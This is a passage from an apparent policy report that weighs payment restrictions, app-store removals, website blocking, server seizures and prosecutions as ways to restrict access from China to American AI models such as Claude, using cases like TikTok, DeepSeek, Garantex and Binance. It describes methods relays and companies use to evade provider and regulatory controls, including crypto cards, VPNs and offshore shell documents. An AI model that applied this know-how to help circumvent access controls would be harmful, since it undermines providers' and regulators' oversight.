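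Relays that sell a cheaper model as Claude are a better target. They resemble sellers of counterfeit software, and Anthropic could plausibly complain as the brand owner. But a complaint would help only if the relay took Visa or Mastercard.

### Paying for Claude in China

Customers usually pay a relay in renminbi through WeChat Pay or Alipay, as Qian describes. The relay, or the merchant who supplies its accounts, then pays Anthropic with a foreign card. American banks and card networks can affect the payment to Anthropic but play no part in the customer's payment.

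In *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026), Chainalysis, an American company that traces crypto payments, reports that 40% of the 100 relays it surveyed accepted crypto, mostly stablecoins (tokens designed to keep the value of an ordinary currency such as the dollar). Chainalysis also notes that relays take ordinary money through WeChat and Alipay.

The 40% is a share of services and counts small and large relays equally, so it doesn't measure how much of the trade runs on crypto. The headline of 方 (2026), *中國AI黑市繞道串接美頂級模型 四成交易用加密幣洗錢付款*, mistakenly gives it as a share of transactions. If crypto payments stopped, the 60 relays that don't accept crypto could carry on as before. Many of the other 40 could presumably ask customers to use WeChat or Alipay, which 16 of the 17 relays in the earlier CISPA study accepted.

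Chainalysis also found that payments from wallets it suspects are Chinese rise in the days after an American model launch, though it says the data cannot confirm why. The company sells tracing services to governments and banks, so it benefits if they regard crypto as important to this trade. It also confuses company rules with law when it writes that the American government bars people in China from using Claude and ChatGPT.

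Crypto payments are in some ways easier for American officials to trace and block than payments through a Chinese app. Crypto transactions appear on a public ledger, and the issuers of the largest dollar stablecoins have frozen tokens at the request of American police. American officials cannot see a WeChat payment between two people in Beijing, and the company that runs WeChat Pay has to follow Chinese regulators.

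WeChat Pay and Alipay are at least as much of a bottleneck as the banks in the spam studies. If the Chinese government told both to drop relays, many relays would lose their main source of income. But Qian thinks the government is not especially motivated to curb developers' access to American models.

American card networks have little influence over payments inside China. In October 2026 Visa got China's approval, but only to prepare a domestic card-clearing business (Dina 2026, *Visa China approval*). Even after that business opens, it will need a Chinese licence, so it is unlikely to enforce an American restriction against the Chinese government's wishes.

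Washington could threaten the companies behind Alipay and WeChat Pay, since both have interests abroad. President Trump signed an order in January 2021 to prohibit transactions with the two apps and several other Chinese apps, but President Biden revoked it before the government implemented it. A similar threat over relays would put ordinary trade and travel at risk to stop a small share of the payments these apps carry.

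Crypto would become more important if the Chinese government did act against relays. China bans crypto trading, but International Business Times' *China's Crypto Ban Pushed $104 Billion in Stablecoin Payments Outside Regulated Firms* (2026) reports that Chainalysis found $104 billion in stablecoin transfers there, mostly outside regulated firms. Relays' more committed customers would therefore probably have another way to pay, though the vDOS study suggests that casual ones might not bother to use it.

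### The card at the other end

The relay's payment to Anthropic is easier to restrict because it normally goes through Visa or Mastercard. But the methods that worked against counterfeiters do not transfer directly, because they targeted a dishonest merchant through the merchant's bank. Here the merchant is Anthropic, which has a legitimate account and the correct category code, and the person to exclude is the cardholder. Any restriction therefore has to work through the bank or company that issued the card.

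Crypto cards have made it harder to cut off payments. They let people spend stablecoins anywhere that accepts Visa or Mastercard, and some issuers barely check who their customers are. Corriere del Ticino's *«Criptocarte» senza controlli, così prosperano i traffici illeciti* (2026) reports that the number of providers rose from 100 to 250 in five months, and that transactions exceeded $1.1 billion in August 2026, triple the level a year earlier. These totals cover every kind of purchase, so they do not show how much went to AI companies.

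China Money Network's *The Interplay Between AI, Crypto, and Illicit Transactions Revealed* (2026) summarizes an investigation by The Economist, which found that people in China use such cards to buy American AI services. The summary also says that in September Anthropic accused Alibaba of using 5,000 accounts to query Claude 151 million times, and alleged that virtual cards had paid for some of the accounts. Alibaba had not responded.

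Visa and Mastercard could require these issuers to verify their customers, since the issuers need the networks' permission to offer cards. Anthropic could also refuse cards from issuers with poor checks on its own, because the first digits of a card number identify the issuer. Counterfeit sellers used this method against McCoy and colleagues, who had to obtain cards from several issuers to continue their study.

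Refusing whole groups of cards would also exclude honest customers. In countries with unstable currencies, people use stablecoin cards for everyday spending, and some of these people live where Anthropic offers Claude. Some card providers instead cap payments to particular companies. A cap could make it harder to fund many accounts from one card while still allowing an ordinary subscription.

Scarcer payment cards would raise a relay's costs only modestly unless Anthropic also closed accounts quickly. Suppose the card for each new account costs the relay an extra $10, and the account supplies $67 worth of use a day, as in the earlier example. If the account lasts 25 days, the extra $10 adds about 0.6 cents to the cost of each dollar of use. If Anthropic closes the account after three days, it adds about 5 cents, a large increase for a relay that charges 14 cents per dollar of use.

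Test purchases may also be more useful to Anthropic than to a card network. Anthropic could buy access from a relay, send a distinctive request and look for it in its own records. This would identify the account the relay used, whichever app the customer paid with. Relays might start screening new customers, as the counterfeiters did, but they would then lose some of those customers.

None of this would do much against large companies such as ByteDance and Ant, because their employees' accounts can be paid for with genuine cards and properly opened bank accounts.

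Payment restrictions would be easier to apply when a government wants to keep its own residents from using a foreign AI service. Its banks could refuse subscription payments to a named supplier, as Norwegian banks refuse payments to named gambling intermediaries. The merchant category code would help little, since an AI subscription can look like any other software purchase. DeepSeek's chatbot, which several governments have restricted, is free, so banks have no payment to refuse.

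## Did removal from app stores hold?

Apple and Google usually removed apps soon after a government made a firm legal demand, which kept most new users away. But people who already had the app could generally keep using it, and some of the best-known apps returned once the government relented or the supplier met its terms.

### What removal stops and what it leaves

Apple's and Google's stores serve nearly all smartphones in most countries outside China. In South Korea, for example, Android phones had a 75% share and iPhones 23% in a 2024 Gallup Korea survey, according to BitPinas' *South Korea Successfully Pushes Google and Apple to Block 28 Crypto Exchanges*. A regulator can therefore reach far more people by persuading two companies than by pursuing dozens of banks. It may still miss some Android users, since most of South Korea's Android phones are Samsungs, which also come with Samsung's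 own store.

When a store removes an app in one country, people there can't install it, and existing users stop receiving updates. They may also be unable to pay through the app. iClarified reported that visitors to the United States could not make purchases or start new subscriptions inside TikTok and its sister apps after Apple removed the apps.

A copy already on a phone keeps working because it connects to the supplier's servers, not to the store. It may eventually fail without updates, but this can take a long time. If 3% of users lost the app each month because they deleted it or replaced their phone and couldn't reinstall it, about 69% would still have it after a year. The lack of updates also matters less for a chatbot than for most apps, because the model runs on the supplier's servers and a year-old copy of the app may still give access to the newest one.

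Removing an app from a store doesn't affect the supplier's website or API, and Android phones can install software from outside Google's store. People with foreign store accounts may also still be able to get the app, because stores normally decide which apps to show based on the country where the user registered. When Apple removed TikTok in January 2025, accounts from other regions still had access, according to heise online's *TikTok blocking egg dance*. Apple later seems to have closed this gap for apps owned by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. iDrop News' *The Great ByteDance Blockade* reported that using a foreign account no longer got around the American block.

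### TikTok

In April 2024, Congress passed a law that gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's American business. If ByteDance had not sold it by then, American companies could no longer lawfully distribute, update or host the app. A company that broke the law could be fined up to $5,000 for each American user who accessed, maintained or updated the app as a result. If Apple had let one million people update TikTok, it could have owed up to $5 billion. TikTok said it had over 170 million American users, so no store could treat the penalty as an ordinary business cost. The law did not penalise users.

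The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. The Biden administration, which had three days left in office, said it would leave enforcement to its successor. TikTok replied that this did not reassure the companies it depended on, according to MacRumors' *Apple Removes TikTok From App Store on iPhones and iPads* (2025), and suspended its American service on the evening of 18 January. ABC News' *TikTok unavailable in app stores, goes dark for some users* (2025) reported that the app was also gone from the Apple, Google and Samsung stores by early the next morning.

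Existing users lost access because TikTok had switched off its service, so the shutdown does not show what removal alone would have done. The next few weeks are more informative because TikTok restored its service in less than a day, after President-elect Trump promised to delay enforcement, but MacRumors (2025) noted that Apple had not put the app back in its store. For 25 days, existing users could watch videos, but new users with American store accounts could not install the app.

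TikTok's hosting providers evidently accepted Trump's word, but Apple and Google wanted firmer protection. On 20 January, his first day in office, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. Apple and Google still waited, perhaps because a later administration could have sought penalties for those 75 days. They restored TikTok to their stores on 13 February after Attorney General Pam Bondi sent a letter of assurance, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in MuckRock's *Attorney General Letters Implementing Executive Order 14166 Application of PAFACA Act*.

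In a later letter to Google, the U.S. Department of Justice irrevocably gave up any claims over the company's dealings with TikTok during the pauses. Lawfare lists ten companies that received letters about the pauses, including Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and the network company Akamai.

The law allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well advanced. Trump instead paused enforcement three times by July 2025, according to Engadget's *Here are the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok*, and ordered a further 120-day pause in September.

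A new American joint venture took over on 22 January 2026, a year after the original deadline. ByteDance kept 19.9%, while Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati investment firm MGX each took 15%, according to *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US* (Schulze, 2026). ByteDance's stake is just below the 20% at which the law treats an app as under foreign control.

The law also required an end to any operational relationship between the American business and ByteDance, but it left the president to decide whether a sale achieved this. The joint venture controls data protection, the security of the algorithm and content moderation. TikTok's global business kept the American advertising, marketing and e-commerce operations, according to a company memo described in Axios' *Scoop* (2025). A stricter president might have decided that this arrangement did not meet the requirement.

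The law failed for a year to keep Americans from using a ByteDance-owned app because the government chose not to enforce it. The app stores removed TikTok at once and restored it only after the president had moved to let it back in. The law worked better as a source of bargaining power, since ByteDance gave up most of its American business. But ByteDance did so while enforcement was on hold, so it is hard to say how much it feared another removal and how much it wanted a deal the president would approve.

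### Crypto exchanges

India brought crypto firms under its anti-money-laundering rules in March 2023. That December, its Financial Intelligence Unit sent notices to nine offshore exchanges for operating without complying with them, and asked for the exchanges' web addresses to be blocked. The nine included Binance, KuCoin, Kraken and Bitfinex, according to NDTV. Apple and Google removed several of the exchanges' apps from their Indian stores in January 2024.

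KuCoin registered with the unit that March, and Binance registered later in 2024. In June, the unit fined Binance 188.2 million rupees (about $2.25 million) for its earlier breaches (FIU-IND, 2024). Losing new customers probably encouraged both exchanges to register. But India was also blocking their websites at the time, and Binance had promised stricter compliance worldwide when it pleaded guilty to American charges in November 2023. The registrations also don't show how many Indians had kept trading through apps they had already installed.

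Binance could not return the same way in the Philippines, because the country's central bank had paused applications for crypto licences in 2022, as BitPinas' *Just In* explained. Internet providers blocked Binance's website in March 2024. On 19 April the country's securities regulator, the SEC, asked Google and Apple to remove Binance's apps, arguing that continued access threatened the security of Filipinos' funds, according to its *SEC moves to remove Binance app in Google, Apple app store* (2024). About a year later, BitPinas reported that the Philippines had still blocked only the websites of unregistered exchanges, not their apps.

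South Korea got a better response from the stores. Its financial intelligence unit, KoFIU, asked Google and Apple to block the apps of unregistered exchanges. Google blocked 17 exchanges on 25 March 2025, and Apple blocked 14 on 11 April. Thirteen exchanges appear on both lists, so the two stores blocked 18 different exchanges, not the 28 in BitPinas' headline. BitPinas' claim that the ban affected 98% of South Koreans counts everyone with an Android phone or iPhone, most of whom presumably never used these exchanges.

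Google's block prevented new installations and updates, according to Asia Business Daily's *Google Blocks Access to Apps of 'Unregistered' Overseas Virtual Asset Operators*. Few exchanges registered as a result. Official surveys covered 17 registered exchanges in the first half of 2025 and 18 in the second (KoFIU, 2025; KoFIU, 2026). The number of people eligible to trade on registered services grew by 3% between the two periods, but this does not show whether the additional people came from the blocked exchanges.

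In December, KoFIU warned that illegal crypto dealers kept increasing despite its requests to block apps. The warning, *텔레그램·오픈채팅방 등에서 활동하는 “불법” 가상자산 취급업자를 조심하세요!* (2025), describes dealers who find customers through Telegram, open chat rooms, YouTube and social media. KoFIU gave no count, so the increase may partly reflect more complaints. A dealer who works through a chat room may have no app of their own for Apple or Google to remove. KoFIU would then have to ask the stores to remove Telegram itself, which many people use for ordinary conversation.

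### DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company how it used personal data and gave it 20 days to reply. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores less than 24 hours later, but installed copies still worked, according to Xinhua's *Italy removes DeepSeek from Google, Apple app stores* (2025).

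DeepSeek told the Garante that it had removed the app from Italian stores itself. It also claimed that it did not operate in Italy and that European data protection law did not apply to it. The Garante rejected these arguments and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. People in Italy could still reach the chatbot through its website on 30 January, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*.

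Under an agreement with South Korea, DeepSeek suspended downloads of its apps there on the evening of 15 February while it worked with the privacy regulator, but people could still use installed copies and the service on personal computers, according to Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025).

By then, Korean use of DeepSeek had collapsed. Korea Economic Daily's *"Privacy Concerns"... China's DeepSeek Usage Plummets Amid Warnings* reports the following figures from the data firm IGAWorks, all from before the suspension.

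| Measure in South Korea | 28 January 2025 | 4 February 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek daily users | 191,556 | 74,688 | −61% |
| DeepSeek new installations | 171,257 | 20,452 | −88% |
| ChatGPT daily users | 605,574 | 739,957 | +22% |
| ChatGPT new installations | 30,971 | 26,985 | −13% |

The newspaper attributes DeepSeek's fall to security concerns, and many Korean agencies and companies were blocking the service or warning staff about it. But public curiosity also peaked on 28 January, and some people would have tried the app once and lost interest anyway. DeepSeek's downloads later fell in China too, where no such ban applied. By July the monthly average there was down more than 72% from the first quarter, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate*. Comparing Korean use in January and March would therefore greatly exaggerate the effect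 of removal.

ChatGPT's growth is also weak evidence that the suspension changed users' behaviour. Asia Business Daily's *"Untrustworthy DeepSeek" Ban Spreads* links the suspension to a rise in ChatGPT's daily users from 760,766 on 16 February to 829,459 the next day. But 16 February was a Sunday, and usage may rise on Mondays anyway because many people use ChatGPT for work or study. DeepSeek had also left the app stores on Saturday evening, so both figures come from after the suspension began.

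The suspension gave the Korean regulator some bargaining power. The regulator found that DeepSeek had transferred user data and prompts without permission. DeepSeek returned to the stores on 28 April, after about ten weeks, with a revised privacy policy in Korean. It had accepted only some of the regulator's recommendations, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

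In Germany, Apple and Google refused to remove DeepSeek. In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, told DeepSeek to either withdraw its app, stop sending German users' data to China, or meet the legal conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek did not comply and had no office in the European Union, so on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

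Such a report requires a platform to review the content and reach a decision, but does not order the platform to remove it. After both companies declined, the commissioner planned to use their internal complaints process and then possibly go to a dispute settlement body, according to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*.

The commissioner calls the approach pragmatic because it lets the regulator act when a foreign company ignores it. But it leaves Apple and Google to settle a difficult legal question about data transfers. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* warns that this could give them a quasi-judicial role and leave an app illegal in one EU country but acceptable in another. A binding order would be fairer to DeepSeek, which could challenge it in court, and Apple and Google would find it much harder to refuse.

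### Who loses access

Removing a chatbot from app stores most affects people who want to try it on their phone and give up when they can't find it. There may be many of them in the weeks after a popular launch, so a government that acts quickly can prevent much casual use. South Korea acted after most of that early rush had passed.

Removal does much less to stop people who already have the app, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to protect personal data. They can keep sending prompts to DeepSeek's servers in China after the app leaves the store. The Korean regulator had to ask them to delete the app or stop entering personal information. They may also be less safe, because they no longer receive security updates.

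Blocking the service on an employer's network, as many Korean companies did, restricts use at work more than removing the app from stores does, because it also stops staff from using the website on office computers. Staff can still use the service on their own phones over mobile connections.

Removing an app from stores has almost no effect on developers, firms and laboratories that build on the model, because they use an API or downloaded weights rather than the phone app. Removing DeepSeek's app from Korean stores would not have interrupted a Korean start-up that used DeepSeek's API or weights.

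Removing an app from stores also adds little to American companies' restrictions on China. Anthropic can decline to offer its app in a country's store without any government order, and relays and laboratories can reach Claude without the app.

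## Did blocking websites and seizing servers hold?

Website blocks have kept most people off the blocked sites, but many users moved to similar sites unless the authorities blocked many sites at once. Seizures cut a site off for users everywhere. When police seized the domains and servers of the Russian crypto exchange Garantex in 2025, they gained valuable records, but a successor opened within days.

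### What each measure interrupts

When a user types a site's name, the browser looks up the site's numerical address in a directory that the user's internet provider usually runs. It then connects to a server at that address. A provider can block the site by removing its name from the directory or by discarding traffic to its address.

A court can order internet providers to block websites. In Britain, copyright owners have obtained such orders from the High Court since 2011. Other countries let a regulator request a block without going to a judge.

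Seizure acts on the site's side of the connection. To seize a domain, officials usually go to the registry, the organisation that keeps the master list of names with a particular ending, such as .com. To seize a server, they need help from police in the country where the server is.

| Measure | What it interrupts | Usual countermove | Who else may lose access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-name block | The name lookup at one internet provider | A copy of the site under a new name; VPNs | Other sites under the same name |
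| Internet-address block | Traffic from one provider to a numerical address | A new address; VPNs | Every site that shares the address |
| Court order on providers | The lookup or the traffic, at each provider the order names | Names and addresses outside the order; VPNs | The same sites, whose owners may not know about the hearing |
| Domain seizure | The name itself, for users everywhere | A new name from a registry in another country | Other sites under the same name |
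| Server seizure | The machines and the data on them | A backup in another country | Other customers with data on those machines |

Address blocks are especially risky because hosting companies often put many sites behind one address. In 2013, Australia's corporate regulator tried to block an investment scam this way and also cut off more than 1,000 unrelated sites, including the Melbourne Free University's. A domain block is safer if the name belongs to one business. But when American officials seized the domain mooo.com in 2011, they briefly took down tens of thousands of innocent sites that used names under it.

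### Australia's blocks on offshore betting

The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) has asked internet providers to block illegal gambling sites since November 2019. *The ACMA blocks 8 new illegal online gambling websites* (Winston, 2026) explains that the agency relies on section 313 of the Telecommunications Act 1997. The corporate regulator used the same section for its mistaken block in 2013.

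By June 2026, providers had blocked 1,751 sites at ACMA's request, according to ACMA's *Latest illegal online gambling websites blocked* (2026). ACMA had put the total at 1,564 in March, so providers blocked 187 more sites in about three months. That is roughly 60 a month, compared with an average of about 20 a month before then.

These figures count blocked websites, and one casino may have several. They also include affiliate sites, which advertise casinos but take no bets. Two sites in the June batch imitated licensed Australian bookmakers, so blocking them may have protected people who thought they were betting legally.

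ACMA also reports that more than 230 illegal services have left the Australian market. This is better evidence of an effect, because these operators gave up Australian customers. But the count starts in 2017, when ACMA began enforcing tougher rules on offshore gambling, and the first block came two years later. Some operators may have left because of formal warnings or the threat of penalties. The faster blocking in 2026 had no obvious effect on departures, which rose only from "over 225" in March to "over 230" in June.

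ACMA's *Action on interactive gambling and gambling advertising* (2026) reports that from January to March the regulator looked into 422 complaints and enquiries, completed 25 investigations covering 60 gambling sites, issued 13 formal warnings and referred 109 websites for blocking. Complaints fell from 143 in January to 110 in March. Complaints are a weak measure of how many people were gambling offshore, because satisfied customers of an illegal casino have no reason to report it.

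Estimates of the gambling that remains are much weaker. When the government announced the blocking scheme, the communications minister, Paul Fletcher, said that Australians spent up to A$400 million a year on illegal sites, according to OzSpeedTest's *ACMA to use s313 to block illegal offshore gambling sites*. More recently, Blask, a company that sells gambling market data, estimated that offshore operators' share of Australian demand grew throughout 2023 and 2024 and peaked at 68.96% in April 2025. Offshore demand then fell sharply, to its lowest level since 2022.

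Blask's index measures demand rather than spending, so its figures can't be compared with the minister's. If its trend is right, offshore gambling grew for years while ACMA was blocking sites. The later fall began about a year before the burst of blocking in spring 2026. It could be a delayed effect of earlier blocks, or something else may have changed in 2025.

Blocking has not stopped fake casinos, which show players a growing balance and then demand a fee to release it. According to *Australia's Fake-Casino Losses Tripled to A$1.6m* (Tupikova, 2026), Australians reported 806 such cases to the government's Scamwatch service in a year, and reported losses tripled to A$1.6 million. That is far less than the minister's A$400 million, though many victims probably never report their losses. A block harms a fake casino less than a real one, because a fake casino needs each victim only once.

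The Australian government has since looked beyond internet providers. Its *Exposure draft Interactive Gambling Amendment (Gambling Reform) Bill 2026 bill overview* (2026) proposed requiring financial institutions and online services to help tackle illegal gambling, including by preventing payments. The final Act passed on 19 August 2026, according to JWS's *Changes to Australian gambling advertising laws*.

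### Blocking one piracy site or many

There is much better evidence from film piracy on how blocking affects users. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied three rounds of court-ordered blocks in Britain. Internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site, in 2012. They blocked 19 more sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. The orders covered six providers with 98% of the market.

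The data came from a company that pays people to let it record their browsing. For the 2014 blocks, the researchers had monthly records on 24,620 people from August 2014 to February 2015. For the two earlier rounds, the company released only averages for ten groups of users.

Almost everyone's provider blocked the sites at the same time, so the researchers had no unaffected comparison group. They instead compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all. For example, in 2014 the 122 heaviest users averaged 1.0 visits a month to paid streaming sites before the blocks and 3.2 afterwards. The average for people who had barely used the blocked sites rose from 1.5 to 2.2. Legal streaming was growing anyway, but it grew more among people who had used the blocked sites most.

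The full analysis applies this comparison to everyone. In simplified form, it estimates

change in log(visits to legal sites) = change common to all users + β × earlier monthly visits to the blocked sites.

For 2014, each additional monthly visit to the blocked sites before November was associated with about 1% more legal viewing afterwards (β = 0.0104). Someone who had made 6.5 such visits a month would have increased their legal viewing by about 7%. Among people observed in all seven months, the average effect was 12%.

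| Sites blocked | Visits to blocked sites | Visits to other piracy sites | Visits to VPN sites | Visits to paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (May 2012) | Fell 80–95% | Rose for torrent sites | Rose | No lasting change |
| 19 (November 2013) | Fell 80–90% | Fell for cyberlockers, but not for torrent sites | Rose | Rose 8% |
| 53 (November 2014) | Fell 88% | Fell | No clear change | Rose 7–12% |

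(Torrent sites help users copy files from one another, while cyberlockers store the files themselves.)

Each round kept most people away from the blocked sites, but only the two larger rounds increased legal viewing. Danaher and colleagues think this is because people have to find a new site, learn to use it and decide whether to trust it. Someone who loses one site probably already knows another, but someone who loses 19 or 53 may find it easier to pay for Netflix.

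Another possible explanation is that the larger rounds made users more afraid of enforcement. Danaher and colleagues consider this less likely, because fear should have reduced visits to torrent sites as well as cyberlockers in 2013. Many of the blocked sites listed links to cyberlockers, so the blocks made files on cyberlockers harder to find, but not torrents. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on one of the study's weaker results, because heavy users of the blocked sites were already moving towards torrent sites before the 2013 blocks began.

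Part of the contrast between the rounds may also be due to Netflix, which launched in Britain only in January 2012 and gave pirates a better legal alternative by 2013 and 2014. But earlier research cited by the study found that the closure of Megaupload, a huge cyberlocker, in January 2012 raised digital revenue from Hollywood films by 6.5% to 8.5%. So some pirates were willing to pay even then, once enough pirated material had disappeared.

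The increases were also modest in absolute terms. Affected users averaged 2.37 visits a month to paid streaming sites after the 2014 blocks, so an increase of 7% to 12% comes to one extra visit every four to six months. The researchers followed users for only three months after each round, which may not have given many of them time to find new piracy sites. The film industry's trade association gives money to the university programme behind the study, though the researchers say it had no control over their work. Later research found that blocking reduced internet traffic but did little to increase legal viewing, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds*.

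A government could use website blocking to steer its residents away from foreign chatbots, especially if they had a good permitted alternative. It would need to block the popular substitutes at the same time. But American officials could not use blocking to keep people in China away from Claude.

### Garantex and Grinex

The United States sanctioned the exchange Garantex in 2022, but it kept operating. It had processed at least $96 billion in crypto since April 2019, according to the U.S. Secret Service (2025), which seized three of its domain names on 6 March 2025. German and Finnish police seized its servers. American officials had already copied the servers and obtained the customer and accounting databases, according to The Record's *Garantex crypto exchange taken down law enforcement operation*.

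The authorities also froze more than $26 million in crypto, according to a summary by the law firm Willkie (2025). Global Ledger's *Same Garantex, different sauce. New Russian exchange Grinex launched* reports that Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, blocked Garantex wallets holding about $28 million. The two amounts are probably largely the same money.

Garantex seems to have prepared for the seizure. Crystal Intelligence, a company that traces crypto payments, found that somebody had registered the domain for a new exchange, Grinex, in 2024 and set up its email that December. The site went live on 10 March 2025, four days after the seizure. Telegram channels linked to Garantex promoted its "familiar functionality", according to TRM Labs' *Grinex Emerges as Likely Garantex Rebrand*.

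Garantex customers began to find their balances at Grinex, and some confirmed receiving their assets. Global Ledger counted 41.7 million USDT in incoming transactions at Grinex soon after its launch. Garantex had processed over $14.5 billion in 2024, or about $40 million a day, so Grinex's early total equaled about one day of Garantex's business, and the frozen money equaled less than a day.

The early total shows that Grinex was operating, but not how much of Garantex's business it eventually recovered. It also covers only one token, whereas the Garantex figure covers all its crypto. Still, the US Treasury later concluded that Garantex had moved its operations to Grinex, according to ICIJ's *Cryptocurrency exchange Garantex lives on despite sanctions, new report unveils* (2025). So the seizures failed to put Garantex's operators out of business, although the copied databases could help investigators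 for years.

Megaupload was harder to replace because its servers held over 25 petabytes of files, which anyone rebuilding it would have had to collect again. An exchange depends more on its customers and its control of their crypto. Its operators can keep both even if police seize every server, unless the police also seize the wallets.

### Relays on 457 networks

AI relays are even easier to replace, because the model runs elsewhere and a relay needs only a small rented server. In this way, relays resemble piracy sites that list links to films stored elsewhere. Danaher and colleagues cite research finding that when German authorities closed one such site, Kino.to, new ones appeared and total piracy did not fall.

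In September 2026, Team Cymru published a scan of the internet for relays serving users in China. It confirmed 10,867 relays over eight days, and the count later passed 80,000 (Markovic 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*). The increase may partly reflect a longer search. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them.

Even if the largest host removed every relay it hosts, about 89% of relays would remain. At least five hosts would have to cooperate to remove half, and probably many more, since most must have fewer relays than the largest. The relays could also quickly move to other hosts.

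Lawful access to frontier models is much more concentrated, because running them takes large numbers of expensive chips. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. To interrupt access to Claude, a government would have to deal with only these four companies, all American. In June 2026, one letter to Anthropic was enough to take two models offline worldwide. The four companies can also close the accounts that relays depend on, wherever the relays' servers are.

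Some relays are still within reach of American courts. Team Cymru examined a cluster of 304 relays at a few American hosting companies. More than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong had connected to them. A hosting company can disconnect a customer who runs a relay, and police could seize the server if they had evidence of a crime, such as the use of stolen accounts. Feldman (2026) argues in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that the American government has the tools to pursue the resellers, but some of them work from offices in Beijing, where American police cannot arrest them.

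Taking down relays would probably inconvenience hobbyists more than AI laboratories. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese AI companies switch automatically to another route when a supplier blocks one. A laboratory that loses one relay may therefore notice only a brief interruption.

Team Cymru gave the relays' internet addresses to the AI suppliers, which can block those addresses without a court order. But only 17 relays in the American cluster sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API. The others may have used other suppliers, or passed their requests through further intermediaries whose addresses Anthropic would see instead. After a relay gives up an address, it may also pass to an innocent customer.

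Mass blocking could also disrupt ordinary businesses. *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (Cimpanu, 2026) notes that companies use similar gateway software to manage their own AI requests and reduce costs. Team Cymru analysed a sample of 100 servers and found that they carried mostly Chinese traffic, but this does not establish that every server on the list relayed traffic for barred users. If just 5% of the 80,000 servers were ordinary company gateways, blocking the whole list would disrupt 4,000 of these gateways.

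The traffic data also cannot show what customers were doing. Over eight days in late August, the Chinese and Hong Kong addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes to the cluster and downloaded more than 7. The 17 relays that contacted Anthropic directly sent it about 81 gigabytes and received about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. Team Cymru thought this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but it could not read the prompts or answers, so it could not confirm distillation.

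Ordinary programming could produce a similar ratio. A coding assistant often sends the model many files and the conversation so far, then receives a few changed lines. A laboratory collecting answers for training might download relatively more, although it could also send long prompts and ask for short grades. The 4,000 addresses are also not a count of customers, since a whole office can share one address and one person can use several.

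Investigators could use a seized relay server to identify customers and see what they asked, because the most common relay program keeps billing records for each user and has a feature for auditing prompts. Investigators looking for distillation would learn more from a few well-chosen servers than from taking thousands offline. But they would also obtain the private questions and code of students and programmers who were not involved in distillation.

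## Did prosecuting the companies behind offshore platforms hold?

American prosecutors made Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, give up major American customers it had concealed for years. But Binance had staff, trading partners and a dollar account in the United States, and its leaders were publicly known. Few AI relays give American prosecutors anything comparable, so any prosecutions will mostly depend on China.

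### How Binance kept its American customers

An exchange based abroad that does a substantial part of its business in the United States must register with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), run an anti-money-laundering programme and report suspicious transactions. Binance, which opened in July 2017, had over a million American users but never registered, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023).

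Binance's founder and chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, wrote in a September 2019 chat quoted by The Record that Binance would not have grown so big if it had blocked Americans from the first day. Americans in its VIP programme for heavy traders at times accounted for 15% to 20% of its transaction fees. In October 2020, a single American customer accounted for 12% of all trading on the exchange.

In 2019, Binance announced that it would block Americans and opened Binance.US, a separate exchange for them. It then tightened its controls in stages, but each stage left a large gap.

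| Date | Control on the main exchange | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to mid-2019 | No check on location | Anyone could trade after giving an email address |
| Mid-2019 | A check on internet addresses | Until January 2021, people with American addresses could continue by certifying that they were not American |
| August 2021 | Identity checks for all users | Existing users without a check could trade until May 2022 |
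| August 2021 | An end to API access for many American firms | Many of the most profitable firms kept their access |
| 2022 | A new test of whether a firm was American | Some firms with American owners and staff stayed |

Some of these gaps were deliberate. In mid-2019, Binance's senior managers met to discuss how to keep the most valuable American customers, starting with the 22 most active. If such a customer had already supplied American documents, staff would privately ask the customer to submit an offshore company's documents instead. If Binance knew only the customer's internet address, staff would suggest using a VPN. Some employees used false names when calling these customers because they feared the practice would leak.

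FinCEN describes one of these customers, Customer A, as the crypto arm of a well-known American trading firm. When Customer A opened its account in January 2018, it gave its country as the USA and named its majority owner, an American citizen. Binance later asked for the documents of a Cayman Islands subsidiary instead. In late 2021 it moved Customer A's fee discounts and other privileges to a new company in the British Virgin Islands. Americans still helped develop that company's trading strategies, and all its ultimate owners were American citizens.

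The new account broke Binance's own procedures, which barred companies that were at least 50% owned by people in a restricted country. Anthropic's ownership rule for Claude has almost the same threshold. The Binance case suggests that the threshold matters less than who can grant exceptions or rewrite the rule. In 2022 Binance changed its definition of an American customer because it would have had to drop important firms under the old one.

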